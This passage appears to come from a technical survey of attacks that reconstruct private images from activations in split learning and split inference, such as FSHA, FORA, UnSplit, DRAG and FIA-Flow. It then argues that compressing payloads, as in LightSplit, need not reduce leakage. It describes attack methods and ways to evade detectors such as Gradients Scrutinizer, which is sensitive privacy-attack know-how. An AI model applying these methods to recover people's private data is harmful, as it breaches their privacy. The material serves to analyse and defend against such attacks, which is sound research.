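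Xu and colleagues also measured how closely each substitute encoder imitated the client at layer 2. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.81 for FORA, 0.59 for PCAT and 0.20 for UnSplit, and the three attacks ranked in the same order on image quality.

Xu and colleagues did not test SDAR, so these results do not show whether FORA is stronger. Their CIFAR-10 client was an easier target than the ResNet-20 that Zhu and colleagues attacked. Judging by the network sizes in the supplement to *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, the activation at layer 2 has 16,384 numbers, twice as many as ResNet-20 sends at level 4, and the substitute encoder has only two convolutional layers.

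Xu and colleagues' tests of auxiliary data fill some gaps left by SDAR and PCAT. When the server used FFHQ instead of held-out CelebA portraits, the PSNR fell from 21.55 to 17.11 dB, nearly tripling the squared error. They suggest this is because face datasets crop and align pictures differently. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of change lowered the PSNR by only 0.6 dB. How much a server loses by lacking images from the client's own source may therefore depend heavily on the subject of the images.

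On CIFAR-10, missing classes hurt the reconstructions more than the change of source did. When the server had only pictures of vehicles, FORA still reconstructed the client's animals, but the PSNR fell to 20.44 dB, from 22.19 dB with all ten classes. With only pictures of animals, the PSNR was 18.43 dB. Having fewer images hurt the reconstructions only slightly. With 1,000 CINIC-10 images, 2% as many as the client had, they kept their outlines and most of their detail.

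FORA has fewer requirements than SDAR. Its images need no labels and do not have to cover the client's classes. It also does not use the server's layers, so it should work unchanged on U-shaped split learning, where SDAR has to train a substitute for the client's last layers. In return, SDAR has extra constraints on its encoder and can decode each batch as it arrives, whereas FORA needs a saved set of activations from the end of training and has no decoder until then.

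### UnSplit: searching for the image and the network together

UnSplit needs the client's architecture but no images at all. Erdoğan and colleagues start with a copy of the client's layers, *f̃*, with random weights, and a candidate image *x̃*. Given an activation *z*, the server alternates between two kinds of update:

- With the weights fixed, it adjusts *x̃* to reduce MSE(*f̃*(*x̃*), *z*) + λ · TV(*x̃*).
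- With the image fixed, it adjusts the weights of *f̃* to reduce MSE(*f̃*(*x̃*), *z*).

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth images. Erdoğan and colleagues alternate between updating the image and updating the weights because updating both together often gave poor results.

The weakness of this method is that a perfect match between activations does not guarantee the right image. Suppose the client has one layer, *z* = *Wx* + *b*, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Now take the photographic negative, 1 − *x*, and a copy of the layer with weights −*W* and bias *b* + *W*·1, where 1 stands for an all-white image. The copy's output is

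−*W*(1 − *x*) + *b* + *W*·1 = *Wx* + *b* = *z*.

The activations match exactly, but the image is wrong. Penalizing total variation does not rule out the negative, because it is just as smooth as the original. The same construction works for a convolutional layer, apart from small effects at the border. Many other pairs of image and weights also produce the same activations, because a change to the weights can often cancel a change to the image.

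Knowing the true weights would remove this ambiguity, but different images can still produce the same activation because many networks set negative values to zero or keep only the largest value in each small region. With a deeper cut, the activation has passed through more of these steps.

UnSplit's copied network often works better than one would expect from its reconstructions. On MNIST, the copy classified 97% of test digits correctly at the shallowest cut, compared with 98% for the client's own network, but its accuracy fell to 63% at the sixth cut. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 58% at the shallowest cut, compared with 71% for the client's network, but Xu and colleagues found UnSplit's reconstructed images close to useless at every cut. The attack is most competitive when the server has very little information. On MNIST, it did about as well as FSHA until FSHA had run for around 1,000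 training steps.

### FSHA: changing the client to fit the decoder

SDAR and FORA adjust a substitute until it resembles the client's layers. The feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), which Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi proposed in *Unleashing the Tiger*, instead trains the client's layers to resemble a network that the server already knows how to invert.

The server abandons the agreed task. It trains a small encoder, which Pasquini and colleagues call the pilot network, together with a decoder, so that the decoder recovers unlabelled public images from the pilot's outputs. It also trains a discriminator *D* to give high scores to the pilot's outputs and low scores to the client's activations. In place of the gradient of the classification loss, it sends the client the gradient of

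log(1 − *D*(*f*(*x*))).

Each update then makes the client's activations harder to tell apart from the pilot's. Once the two overlap, the server passes the client's activations through its decoder. The server does not need to know the client's task or architecture. In the U-shaped form, it sends arbitrary values to the client's last layers and ignores the gradient that comes back.

The server's power comes from choosing the target. Pasquini and colleagues kept the pilot network shallow, so its outputs were easy to invert, and gave the client no reason to discard detail. Reconstructions became accurate after about 1,000 steps on MNIST and 3,000 on CelebA. A deeper cut slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. Replacing the server's CelebA images with another face collection also made little difference, and the server could reconstruct images of infants when its own images contained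 none. These FSHA results don't fit the description in *CausShield* (2026), which groups FSHA with UnSplit and PCAT as attacks that often weaken at deep cuts or with mismatched data. The description does fit UnSplit and PCAT.

Adding noise to the client's updates does not necessarily stop the attack either. In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) trained the client with differential privacy, which limits the influence of individual examples by adding noise to gradients. FSHA still reconstructed images with low error at every privacy level tested.

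The forged gradients also make the attack detectable. In normal training, examples with the same label produce more similar gradients than examples with different labels. FSHA does not use labels, so its gradients lack this pattern. A detector called Gradients Scrutinizer checks for the pattern and halts training if it is missing. Xu and colleagues started it at step 450 because the pattern is not clear early in normal training either. On CIFAR-10, it detected FSHA soon enough to leave only poor reconstructions. *SplitOut* (2023) proposes detecting a hijacking server's gradients as outliers. Some newer active attacks evade such tests, but Cihangiroglu and colleagues still regard passive attacks as the main practical threat because FSHA is detectable.

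### Why a plain decoder blurs

A decoder trained to minimise squared error has a limit that more training cannot remove. If several images could have produced the same activation, the output with the lowest expected error is their average:

*r*\*(*z*) = E[*x* | *z*].

Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* that these decoders return an image that is blurry wherever the possible inputs differ. For example, if the activation shows that part of a picture is grass but not where each blade lies, the decoder returns the average of all possible arrangements, which is a flat green patch.

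A generative image prior, a network trained on many photographs to produce sharp, natural images, replaces the blur with plausible detail. For the patch of grass, it can draw convincing blades but can't recover the positions of the real ones. The added detail can therefore raise the pixel error. If a generator picked a candidate at random, with the correct probabilities given *z*, its expected squared error would be exactly twice that of the candidates' average, a loss of 3 dB in PSNR, even though the picture would look far better.

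Most of these attacks target split inference, in which a device runs the first layers of a trained network and sends the activation to a server for a prediction. They usually assume that the attacker can either query the device's layers or read their weights. A server in ordinary split learning can do neither. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) defends the stronger assumption, that the attacker can read the weights, by noting that many systems now use publicly available image encoders unchanged, so the server may hold an exact copy.

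An attacker without the required access could also use a substitute encoder. Xu and colleagues combined FORA's encoder with a face generator and obtained better-looking CelebA reconstructions, but they showed only example images and reported no scores.

### FIA-Flow

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that requires querying the device's layers but not knowing their weights. The attacker runs up to 4,096 ImageNet photographs through those layers and records the activation each one produces. An alignment network learns from these pairs to turn an activation into a latent code, the compact description of an image that a pretrained autoencoder uses. A second network, built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, moves this code towards the codes of natural photographs in a single step, and the autoencoder turns the result into a picture.

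Ren and colleagues also tested the alignment network without the generator. This version, which they called FIA-Align, serves as the plain decoder. The table's last column shows how often a standard classifier assigned the reconstruction to the original image's true class.

| Attacked layer | Version | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, early | FIA-Align | 29.86 | 0.157 | 64.3% |
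| | FIA-Flow | 30.01 | 0.100 | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, last block | FIA-Align | 20.36 | 0.643 | 4.4% |
| | FIA-Flow | 20.31 | 0.397 | 36.8% |
| DINOv2, last block | FIA-Align | 19.92 | 0.609 | 9.2% |
| | FIA-Flow | 20.13 | 0.411 | 42.8% |

The generator hardly changed the pixel error, but it made the subject much easier to recognise. It receives only the output of the alignment network, so it cannot add information about the private image. That blurry output already contained information about the class, and the generator turned it into a picture that a classifier could classify correctly. The fall in LPIPS is weaker evidence, because Ren and colleagues trained the generator to reduce LPIPS.

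Perera and colleagues repeated the comparison on five networks. FIA-Flow's LPIPS was less than half of FIA-Align's on every one, while the PSNR differed by less than 0.2 dB.

Ren and colleagues increased the number of generation steps from one to ten on the last block of ResNet-50, and the PSNR fell from 20.31 to 19.21 dB. But a vision-language model asked to describe the original and the reconstruction identified the same main object in 38% of cases, up from 18%. A client who looked only at PSNR would conclude that the attack had become weaker.

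### DRAG

DRAG needs the weights of the client's layers and works on one image at a time. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, Lei and colleagues estimate the finished image, run it through the client's layers and compare the result with the activation they want to invert. They use the gradient of the difference to adjust the next step. A variant, DRAG++, starts from a plain decoder's output with some noise added, rather than from pure noise.

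They attacked CLIP-ViT-B/16, a widely used image encoder with twelve main layers, and compared both versions with a plain decoder trained on activation-image pairs. In the table, MS-SSIM is SSIM computed at several resolutions. "DINO" is the similarity between the original and reconstructed images, as measured by another pretrained network. Higher values mean the images are more similar.

| Cut | Attack | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DINO |
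|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first main layer | Plain decoder | 0.991 | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| | DRAG | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.926 |
| | DRAG++ | 0.961 | 0.049 | 0.923 |
| After layer 12 | Plain decoder | 0.744 | 0.362 | 0.666 |
| | DRAG | 0.674 | 0.186 | 0.933 |
| | DRAG++ | 0.726 | 0.169 | 0.949 |

At the shallowest cut, the activation determines the image almost completely, and the plain decoder does better than the diffusion model on every score. After layer 12, the plain decoder still reconstructs the overall structure slightly better, but the diffusion model recovers much more of what the picture shows. Lei and colleagues used only thirty test images, so small gaps between the scores are weak evidence.

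To see how much the prior contributed, they replaced the general-purpose diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of bedrooms. After layer 3, MS-SSIM barely changed, going from 0.950 to 0.949. After layer 12, it fell from 0.674 to 0.396, and LPIPS rose from 0.186 to 0.494. The activations were the same with both models, so the good scores at layer 12 had depended heavily on what the general-purpose model had learned about ordinary photographs. This may have helped the attack interpret information in the activation, or it may have let the attack guess common details correctly. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

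### Progressive feature optimisation

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes access to the weights. Its attack, PFO (progressive feature optimisation), uses StyleGAN2, a generator trained on faces. PFO starts in a similar way to GLASS, an earlier attack that searches for the generator input whose image best reproduces the target activation. It then adjusts the values passed between the generator's internal blocks, from the early blocks, which control the overall face, to the later ones, which control fine detail. At each stage, it keeps the values within a set distance of where they started, because larger changes can produce unnatural images. Qiu and colleagues ran 20,000 search steps.

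The comparison covers attacks on ResNet-18 on CelebA at three cuts and includes a plain decoder. All the attacks in the table could use other CelebA portraits.

| Cut | Plain decoder: PSNR / LPIPS | GLASS | PFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 25.1 / 0.241 | 29.3 / 0.090 | 33.1 / 0.048 |
| Middle | 23.0 / 0.279 | 25.5 / 0.146 | 27.4 / 0.118 |
| Deep | 20.8 / 0.292 | 20.3 / 0.239 | 21.8 / 0.223 |

At the shallow cut, PFO's PSNR was 8 dB higher than the plain decoder's, so its squared error was about one-sixth as large. Invented detail would not reduce pixel error this much. PFO's search can check every candidate against the real client's layers, and it recovered true detail that the decoder had missed. At the deep cut, the gain was only 1 dB. GLASS had a lower PSNR there than the plain decoder but a better LPIPS, as expected when a generator replaces blur with plausible detail.

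A poorly matched prior can remove the advantage. With a generator trained on FFHQ, PFO's PSNR at the deep cut fell to 18.9 dB and its LPIPS rose to 0.318, both worse than the plain decoder's scores. The comparison favours the decoder, which had trained on CelebA images, but a realistic face from PFO can still be further from the private image than a blurry one. None of the four scores that Qiu and colleagues report measures whether the reconstructed face belongs to the right person.

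Generating several reconstructions from one activation would help identify invented details. FIA-Flow always returns the same picture for a given activation and doesn't mark which parts are uncertain. Perera and colleagues predict the mean and spread of the latent codes of the possible images, then generate an image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. The activation doesn't determine the details that change between draws, so details that stay the same are more likely to be real, although the generator could still repeat the same wrong guess.

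### The attacks compared

In this table, "batch" means a trained decoder can process many activations in one pass, and "per image" means the attack runs a separate search for each one. Liu and colleagues class UnSplit as an inference-time attack, but Erdoğan and colleagues also ran it on clients that had not yet trained.

| Attack | Access | Auxiliary data | Operation | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
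| SDAR | activations and the server's own layers | labelled images from the client's classes | batch | training |
| PCAT | activations and the server's own layers | labelled images, often a few private ones in tests | batch, then per-image refinement | training, with decoding afterwards |
| FORA | activations only | unlabelled images of the same kind | batch | training, with decoding afterwards |
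| FSHA | activations and forged gradients | unlabelled images of the same kind | batch | training |
| UnSplit | activations and the client's architecture | none | per image | training or inference |
| FIA-Flow | queries to the client's layers | up to 4,096 images and a pretrained generator | batch | inference |
| DRAG | the client's weights | a pretrained diffusion model; DRAG++ also needs images | per image | inference |
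| PFO | the client's weights | images to train a generator | per image | inference |

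## Why fewer numbers need not mean less leakage

A heavily compressed payload can still reveal a lot about an image. A short proof supports the intuition that the server learns less when a client compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers to a payload of 128, but it depends on three conditions that real clients and attackers often break. Even when those conditions hold, the proof does not show how much protection compression adds.

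### The data-processing inequality

The mutual information I(*a*; *b*) measures, in bits, how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on *b* alone can increase it. So if a client computes an activation *z* from an image *x*, and then a payload *p* from *z*,

I(*x*; *p*) ≤ I(*x*; *z*).

In LightSplit, the compression scheme that Cihangiroglu and colleagues propose, the client compresses the activation *z* with a random projection, *p* = *R*ᵀ*z*, where *R* is a fixed random matrix whose *k* columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. By the data-processing inequality, *p* cannot contain information about the image that *z* lacked. The server then expands *p* back to 4,096 numbers so that its own layers can process it, but this cannot restore what the projection removed.

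An attacker wants a low reconstruction error, and a payload that carries fewer bits of information about the input sometimes allows a lower error. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. An unknown number is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A player bets on either 1 or 2, and so always loses when the number is 0. Before betting, the player sees one of two clues. The example's probabilities imply that the first clue carries about 0.31 bits of information about the number and the second about 0.66 bits. Yet the player wins half the time with the first clue and only three-eighths of the time with the second. Much of the second clue's information is about whether the number is 0, which doesn't help the player choose between 1 and 2.

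### When compression cannot help the attacker

A result about error needs a different argument. Let *p* be a longer payload and *q* a shorter one, and suppose that:

1. *q* can be computed from *p*, for example by dropping some of its numbers.
2. The client's layers are the same in both cases.
3. The attacker always uses the best possible decoder for the payload it receives.

Suppose the client compresses *p* further, to *q* = *c*(*p*), and let *r* be the best decoder for *q*. An attacker who receives *p* can compute *c*(*p*) and apply *r*, which gives the same reconstructions as an attacker would get from *q*. The best decoder for *p* must do at least as well, so the further compression cannot reduce the attacker's error.

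Rauh and colleagues use this argument for any decision and any measure of success, so it covers SSIM and LPIPS as well as MSE. For squared error, the best decoder is again the average E[*x* | *p*], and the change in error has a simple formula:

error(*q*) − error(*p*) = E‖E[*x* | *p*] − E[*x* | *q*]‖².

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it is never negative. It is zero when the missing numbers would not have changed the attacker's best guess. A client can therefore meet all three conditions, compress further and gain no protection.

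The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse. If *q* cannot be produced from *p*, even with the help of random noise, then *q* is more useful than *p* for some distribution of inputs and some measure of success. That measure need not be pixel error, so a reversal is possible but not certain.

The proof also applies to the depth of the cut. Within one trained network, each deeper activation is a function of the shallower ones, so an ideal attacker cannot do better at a deeper cut than at a shallower one. PCAT reconstructed STL-10 images slightly better at level 7 than at level 6, but this must be due to either the attack itself or differences between the two trained networks.

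### Payloads that do not nest

Random projections of different sizes meet the first condition only if the client designs them that way. If the client draws a matrix with 512 columns and uses only the first 256 for a shorter payload, the shorter payload is part of the longer one. If the client instead draws a fresh matrix for each size, the shorter payload includes directions that the longer one misses, and for a particular pair of matrices it may reveal more.

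This matters less when averaging over many draws, because the first 256 columns of a random 512-column matrix are a random 256-column matrix. If the other two conditions hold, the average error over all possible matrices cannot fall as the payload shrinks. If the error does fall in a single experiment, the particular matrices drawn could be the reason.

Averaging does not help with a channel bottleneck, a trained 1×1 convolution that replaces the channels at each position with a smaller number of weighted sums. For example, 64 channels become eight sums at a compression ratio of 8 and four at a ratio of 16. The client trains a separate bottleneck for each ratio, so the four sums need not be combinations of the eight.

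### Clients that retrain

Compression also changes what the client's layers learn. With a random projection, the client receives the gradient for the payload and multiplies it by *R* to get the gradient for the activation. Changes to the activation that *R* would discard don't affect the loss, so they receive no gradient. Training therefore moves the features that the classifier needs into the *k* directions that *R* keeps. Cihangiroglu and colleagues rely on this adaptation to preserve accuracy, but the adaptation violates the second condition.

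The data-processing inequality does not show that LightSplit leaks less than an uncompressed baseline. The inequality relates a payload only to the activation from which the same client computed it. In an experiment, the baseline activation comes from a different client, one that trained without the projection.

In a hypothetical example, an image consists of three independent numbers with mean zero and variances 9, 1 and 1, and each number the client sends is a copy of one of them. The attacker recovers every number sent exactly and guesses zero for any that are missing, so the expected squared error is the total variance of the missing numbers.

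| What the client has learned to send | What is missing | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers: both inputs with variance 1 | the input with variance 9 | 9 |
| One number: the input with variance 9 | both inputs with variance 1 | 2 |

Halving the payload lowers an optimal attacker's reconstruction error from 9 to 2. Training could produce this result if the two small inputs predict the label well together but poorly on their own. A client that can send two numbers would then send that pair, but a client that can send only one would send the large input if that was the best single predictor.

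The one-number payload also conveys fewer bits, so counting bits would not reveal the problem. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and each transmitted number carries noise of variance 0.01, the one-number payload conveys about 4.9 bits, compared with about 6.7 for the two-number payload. But it contains the part of the image that matters most for squared error.

### Attackers that make mistakes

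The third condition fails whenever the attacker's decoder is worse than the best one possible. For example, suppose one number in the payload reveals an input *x* with mean zero and variance *v*, but the decoder has learned the wrong sign and returns −*x*. The error is then 2*x*, so the expected squared error is 4*v*. If the client compresses further and deletes that number, the decoder guesses zero and the expected squared error drops to *v*, because the attacker has lost information that the decoder was misusing.

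The same can happen without a complete reversal of sign. If the decoder's estimate *x̂* also has mean zero, its expected squared error is

*v* − 2 · Cov(*x*, *x̂*) + Var(*x̂*).

Deleting the number therefore helps the attacker whenever Var(*x̂*) is more than twice Cov(*x*, *x̂*). A decoder meets this condition if its guesses vary widely but correlate only weakly with the true values.

Sign errors are a real risk for a server that has to imitate the client's layers. If *x* is as likely to be positive as negative, then −*x* can have the same distribution, and neither FORA's losses nor SDAR's activation discriminator can detect the flip on their own. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, prove a more general version for a client with a single linear layer. Let *X* be the matrix of private data, *W* the layer's starting weights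 and *U* any rotation or reflection. Since *UU*ᵀ is the identity matrix,

(*XU*)(*U*ᵀ*W*) = *XW*.

If *U* is an orthogonal matrix, the data *XU* with weights *U*ᵀ*W* produce the same activations as *X* with *W*, and still do after every step of ordinary gradient descent. A server that knows nothing about the data in advance can therefore recover it only up to an unknown rotation or reflection.

In practice, the server can rule out most rotations because they would turn photographs into noise. An attack's success then depends on how well it uses that knowledge. Semenov and colleagues found that UnSplit and FSHA, which can reconstruct images from convolutional clients, failed when the client used fully connected layers. Those failures do not show that the activations lacked the information needed for reconstruction, since another attack might have extracted it.

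Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to describe what a limited attacker can learn. They fix a set of predictors, written 𝒱, that the observer is able to use. The usable information in a payload is the improvement that the best predictor in 𝒱 gains from seeing it:

I_𝒱(*p* → *x*) = H_𝒱(*x*) − H_𝒱(*x* | *p*),

where each H is the lowest average prediction loss that a member of 𝒱 can achieve, first without the payload and then with it. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information. If it contains only linear decoders scored by squared error, it is the amount of variance that the best one explains.

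Processing can increase usable information. An encrypted message determines the original text, so an observer with unlimited computing power loses nothing by receiving the text encrypted, but a human reader can use it only after someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the usual theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power.

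A compressor could help an attacker in the same way. It might combine features into a form that is easier to decode, or leave the substitute encoder with fewer numbers to imitate. Cihangiroglu and colleagues measured some cases in which an attack recovered more at a higher compression ratio, although these results alone are not enough to tell which condition failed. Researchers can train a reference decoder on true pairs of payload and image, which removes the errors that come from imitating the client's layers. But its size and number of training examples are limited, so it may also fall short of the best possible decoder.

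### Counting bits

Even if all three conditions hold, the payload may still be large enough to hold most of the information an attacker wants. The table uses the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with eight bits per pixel value and 32 bits per number the client sends.

| Item | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed activation | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Image | 3,072 | 24,576 |
| Payload at a ratio of 8 | 512 | 16,384 |
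| Payload at a ratio of 16 | 256 | 8,192 |
| Payload at a ratio of 32 | 128 | 4,096 |
| Label, one of ten equally common classes | | 3.3 |

At a ratio of 32, the payload has one-sixth as many bits as the raw image but more than 1,200 times as many as the label. The classifier needs only enough information to choose the label, and the payload's format allows the remaining bits to describe the individual image. The payload can also hold more of the image than the one-sixth figure suggests, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and a good description of the picture takes far fewer bits than the raw image's 24,576.

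The table counts one payload per image, but a client that trains for 100 epochs sends 100 payloads per image. At a ratio of 32, the server receives 12,800 numbers per image, about four times as many as the image contains. Many of these numbers are redundant, and the attacks described earlier do not combine payloads from different epochs. Still, the size of one training step's payload does not limit what the server receives over a whole run.

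These figures are upper limits on what a payload can carry, and a trained network will not use every bit. A learned decoder probably gains little from the last digits of a 32-bit number. If only eight bits of each number were meaningful, the 128 numbers would carry 1,024 bits, still about 300 times as many as are needed to encode the label.

The calculation depends on finite precision, without which mutual information cannot be used to tell compression ratios apart. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that when the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between input and activation is infinite for almost any choice of weights. The proof covers several common types of network, though not those with the ordinary ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The mutual information is infinite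 because a real number has infinitely many digits, and tiny variations in the activation can preserve them. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) discusses a network that narrows in steps from 12 inputs to two outputs. In theory, the mutual information with the input is infinite at every layer, so the data-processing inequality still holds, but only with infinity on both sides.

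Real images have a finite number of possible pixel values, so the mutual information is finite, but it has little to do with how hard an image is to reconstruct. Suppose the input is equally likely to be any of 50,000 training images. If no two images share a payload, the mutual information is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whichever layer the payload comes from and whether it has 512 numbers or 128. This quantity measures whether the payload identifies an image from a known list.

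Researchers sometimes avoid these problems by rounding activations to a grid before they estimate mutual information. The estimate then depends on the grid's cell size. It can also violate the data-processing inequality, because the rounded output of a deeper layer is not a function of the rounded output of a shallower one.

### What a random projection preserves

Random projections keep a classifier accurate because they roughly preserve the distances between points. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise. Take *n* points in *d* dimensions and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If *k* is at least a constant times ε⁻² log *n*, some linear map to *k* dimensions changes every squared distance between two of the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A suitably scaled random map has this property with high probability. For a projection with orthonormal columns, the guarantee for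 two activations *a* and *b* is

(1 − ε)‖*a* − *b*‖² ≤ (*d*/*k*) · ‖*R*ᵀ*a* − *R*ᵀ*b*‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*a* − *b*‖².

The factor *d*/*k* is necessary because the projection keeps, on average, only a fraction *k*/*d* of the squared distance. Cihangiroglu and colleagues omit this factor from their statement of the lemma. The omission does not affect privacy, since the server knows *d* and *k* and can rescale the payload itself.

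The required number of dimensions depends on the number of points *n* and the tolerance ε, but not on the original dimension *d*. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that the dependence on ε and *n* cannot be improved in general, even with nonlinear maps. Some sets of points need that many dimensions, though more structured sets may need fewer.

For a single pair of activations, 128 dimensions are enough to estimate the distance fairly accurately. When *d* = 4,096, the rescaled squared distance is typically off by about 12% at *k* = 128 and 6% at *k* = 512. Guaranteeing accuracy for every pair in a large dataset takes more dimensions. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (Blocki, Blum and colleagues, 2012) gives a version of the lemma in which a random Gaussian matrix misses the tolerance ε for any given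 pair with probability at most 2·exp(−ε²*k*/8). By that bound, keeping the squared distances for all 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 activations within 40% would take about 1,080 dimensions. At *k* = 128, a compression ratio of 32, the lemma therefore covers typical pairs but not every pair.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues use the lemma to argue that classes stay separate after projection. But the lemma also applies to images within a class, so two photographs of horses with clearly different activations will probably have different payloads. The projection preserves differences between individual images about as well as differences between classes, and a decoder can use both.

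### Recovering an image from few measurements

A payload of 128 numbers cannot determine an arbitrary activation of 4,096 numbers. The projection discards 3,968 directions, so infinitely many activations that differ only in those directions produce the same payload. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows how to recover a signal anyway when its structure is known. In the classic version, the signal is sparse, meaning that most of its values are zero when it is written in a suitable form.

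Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, replaced sparsity with an image generator. Let *G* be a generator that turns *s* latent numbers into an image with *n* pixel values. Someone measures an unknown image *x* through a random matrix *A* and obtains *m* numbers,

*y* = *Ax* + *η*,

where *η* is noise and *m* is much smaller than *n*. To recover the image, one searches for latent numbers *u* that make *AG*(*u*) as close as possible to *y*. The search covers only images that the generator can produce, which are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations.

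Their main theorem applies to a generator with *D* layers that uses ReLU functions. Suppose *A* has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/*m*, and *m* is at least a constant times *s* · *D* · log *n*. If the search comes within *τ* of the smallest possible mismatch, then with high probability the recovered image *G*(*û*) satisfies

‖*G*(*û*) − *x*‖ ≤ 6 · min ‖*G*(*u*) − *x*‖ + 3‖*η*‖ + 2*τ*.

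The minimum in the first term is the distance from the true image to the nearest one the generator can produce. The other two terms come from measurement noise and an imperfect search. If all three terms are small, the recovered image is close to the true one, however many pixels it has.

A second theorem covers any generator whose output changes by at most *L* times the change in its latent vector, a class that includes most modern architectures. It requires on the order of *s* · log(*Lr*/*δ*) measurements, restricts the search to latent vectors of length at most *r*, and adds 2*δ* to the error. *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) shows that this kind of extra error is unavoidable for such a broad class of generators.

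The proof rests on a property of *A*. For any two images *x*₁ and *x*₂ that the generator can produce,

‖*A*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)‖ ≥ *γ*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ − *δ*,

for some positive *γ* and a *δ* that is zero or small. Two clearly different images must give different measurements, so if two images both match the payload, they must be similar. Bora and colleagues derive this property from the same distance preservation that underlies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, and point out that their results hold for other random matrices that have it. The property that keeps classes apart for the classifier therefore also helps an attacker who has a good generator.

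In their experiments, they trained a generator with 100 latent numbers on CelebA portraits of 64×64 pixels, each with 12,288 values. They then recovered reasonable likenesses of portraits outside the training set from 500 random measurements of each, a compression ratio of about 25. The squared error per value was 0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the search had the entire image as input, its closest match had an error of 0.020, or 0.005 on the smaller scale. Most of the error therefore came from the generator's limits rather than the missing measurements.

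On MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels, reconstructions from a generator with 20 latent numbers stopped improving after about 100 measurements. A client that cut its payload from 784 numbers to 100 would therefore have gained almost no protection against this attack. A standard method based on sparsity kept improving, but it needed more than 500 measurements to overtake the generator. When the generator itself had produced the images, Bora and colleagues recovered them almost perfectly from very few measurements.

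Several assumptions separate these results from split learning:

- The generator must suit the private images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the guarantee depends on the prior being approximately correct.
- The search must succeed. Bora and colleagues used gradient descent, which worked well in their tests but has no general guarantee. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) later proved that a modified search succeeds, but for generators with random weights and not for trained ones.
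- The measurements must be random and independent of the generator. A channel bottleneck is not random. In LightSplit the matrix is random, but the client's layers adapt to it during training.
- The theorem concerns measurements of the image, while a client projects an activation. An attacker who knew the client's layers *f* could search for latent numbers that make *f*(*G*(*u*)) match the payload. The theorem would then bound the error in the activation, and a small error there does not ensure a small error in the image. A real server would also have to replace *f* with a substitute.

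The theorem also does not specify the constant in the number of measurements, so it does not show that 128 numbers are enough for any particular kind of image. The factor of 6 is also loose, since squaring the distances to compare MSE turns it into 36. But the theorem does undermine the argument that an attack must fail because the payload has fewer numbers than the image. The number of measurements an attacker needs depends mainly on the complexity of the generator, and only logarithmically on the number of pixels.

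### Why formal privacy needs noise

Differential privacy offers a guarantee against any attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and background knowledge. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring inputs *X* and *X′* and every set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*X′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Neighbouring inputs differ in one small part, such as a single person's answer to one question. When ε and δ are small, both inputs produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, so an observer cannot tell with confidence which one was used. Here ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the tolerance in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

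A projection by a known matrix cannot meet this definition unless the client adds randomness, because the same input always gives the same payload. An attacker who has narrowed the input down to two candidates can project both and see which one matches the payload. In LightSplit, the server knows *R*, so *R* provides no secrecy.

Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, solve this by adding Gaussian noise to each number after the projection. They assume that everyone knows the matrix. If the payloads of neighbouring inputs are at most a distance *w* apart, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least

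σ = *w* · √(2(ln(1/(2δ)) + ε)) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 4.9*w*. The noise per number does not depend on *k*, so a shorter payload needs less noise in total. Projection helps formal privacy in this way, but the noise provides the guarantee. Kenthapadi and colleagues note that other researchers had broken an earlier scheme that used random projections to preserve distances.

The amount of noise needed depends on what the client wants to hide. Kenthapadi and colleagues protect one attribute of one person, and changing that attribute changes the payload only slightly. Hiding which of two photographs a client sent would require setting *w* to the distance between their payloads, and the noise in every number would then be almost five times that distance. Rescaling the payload would not help, because the signal and the required noise would change by the same factor.

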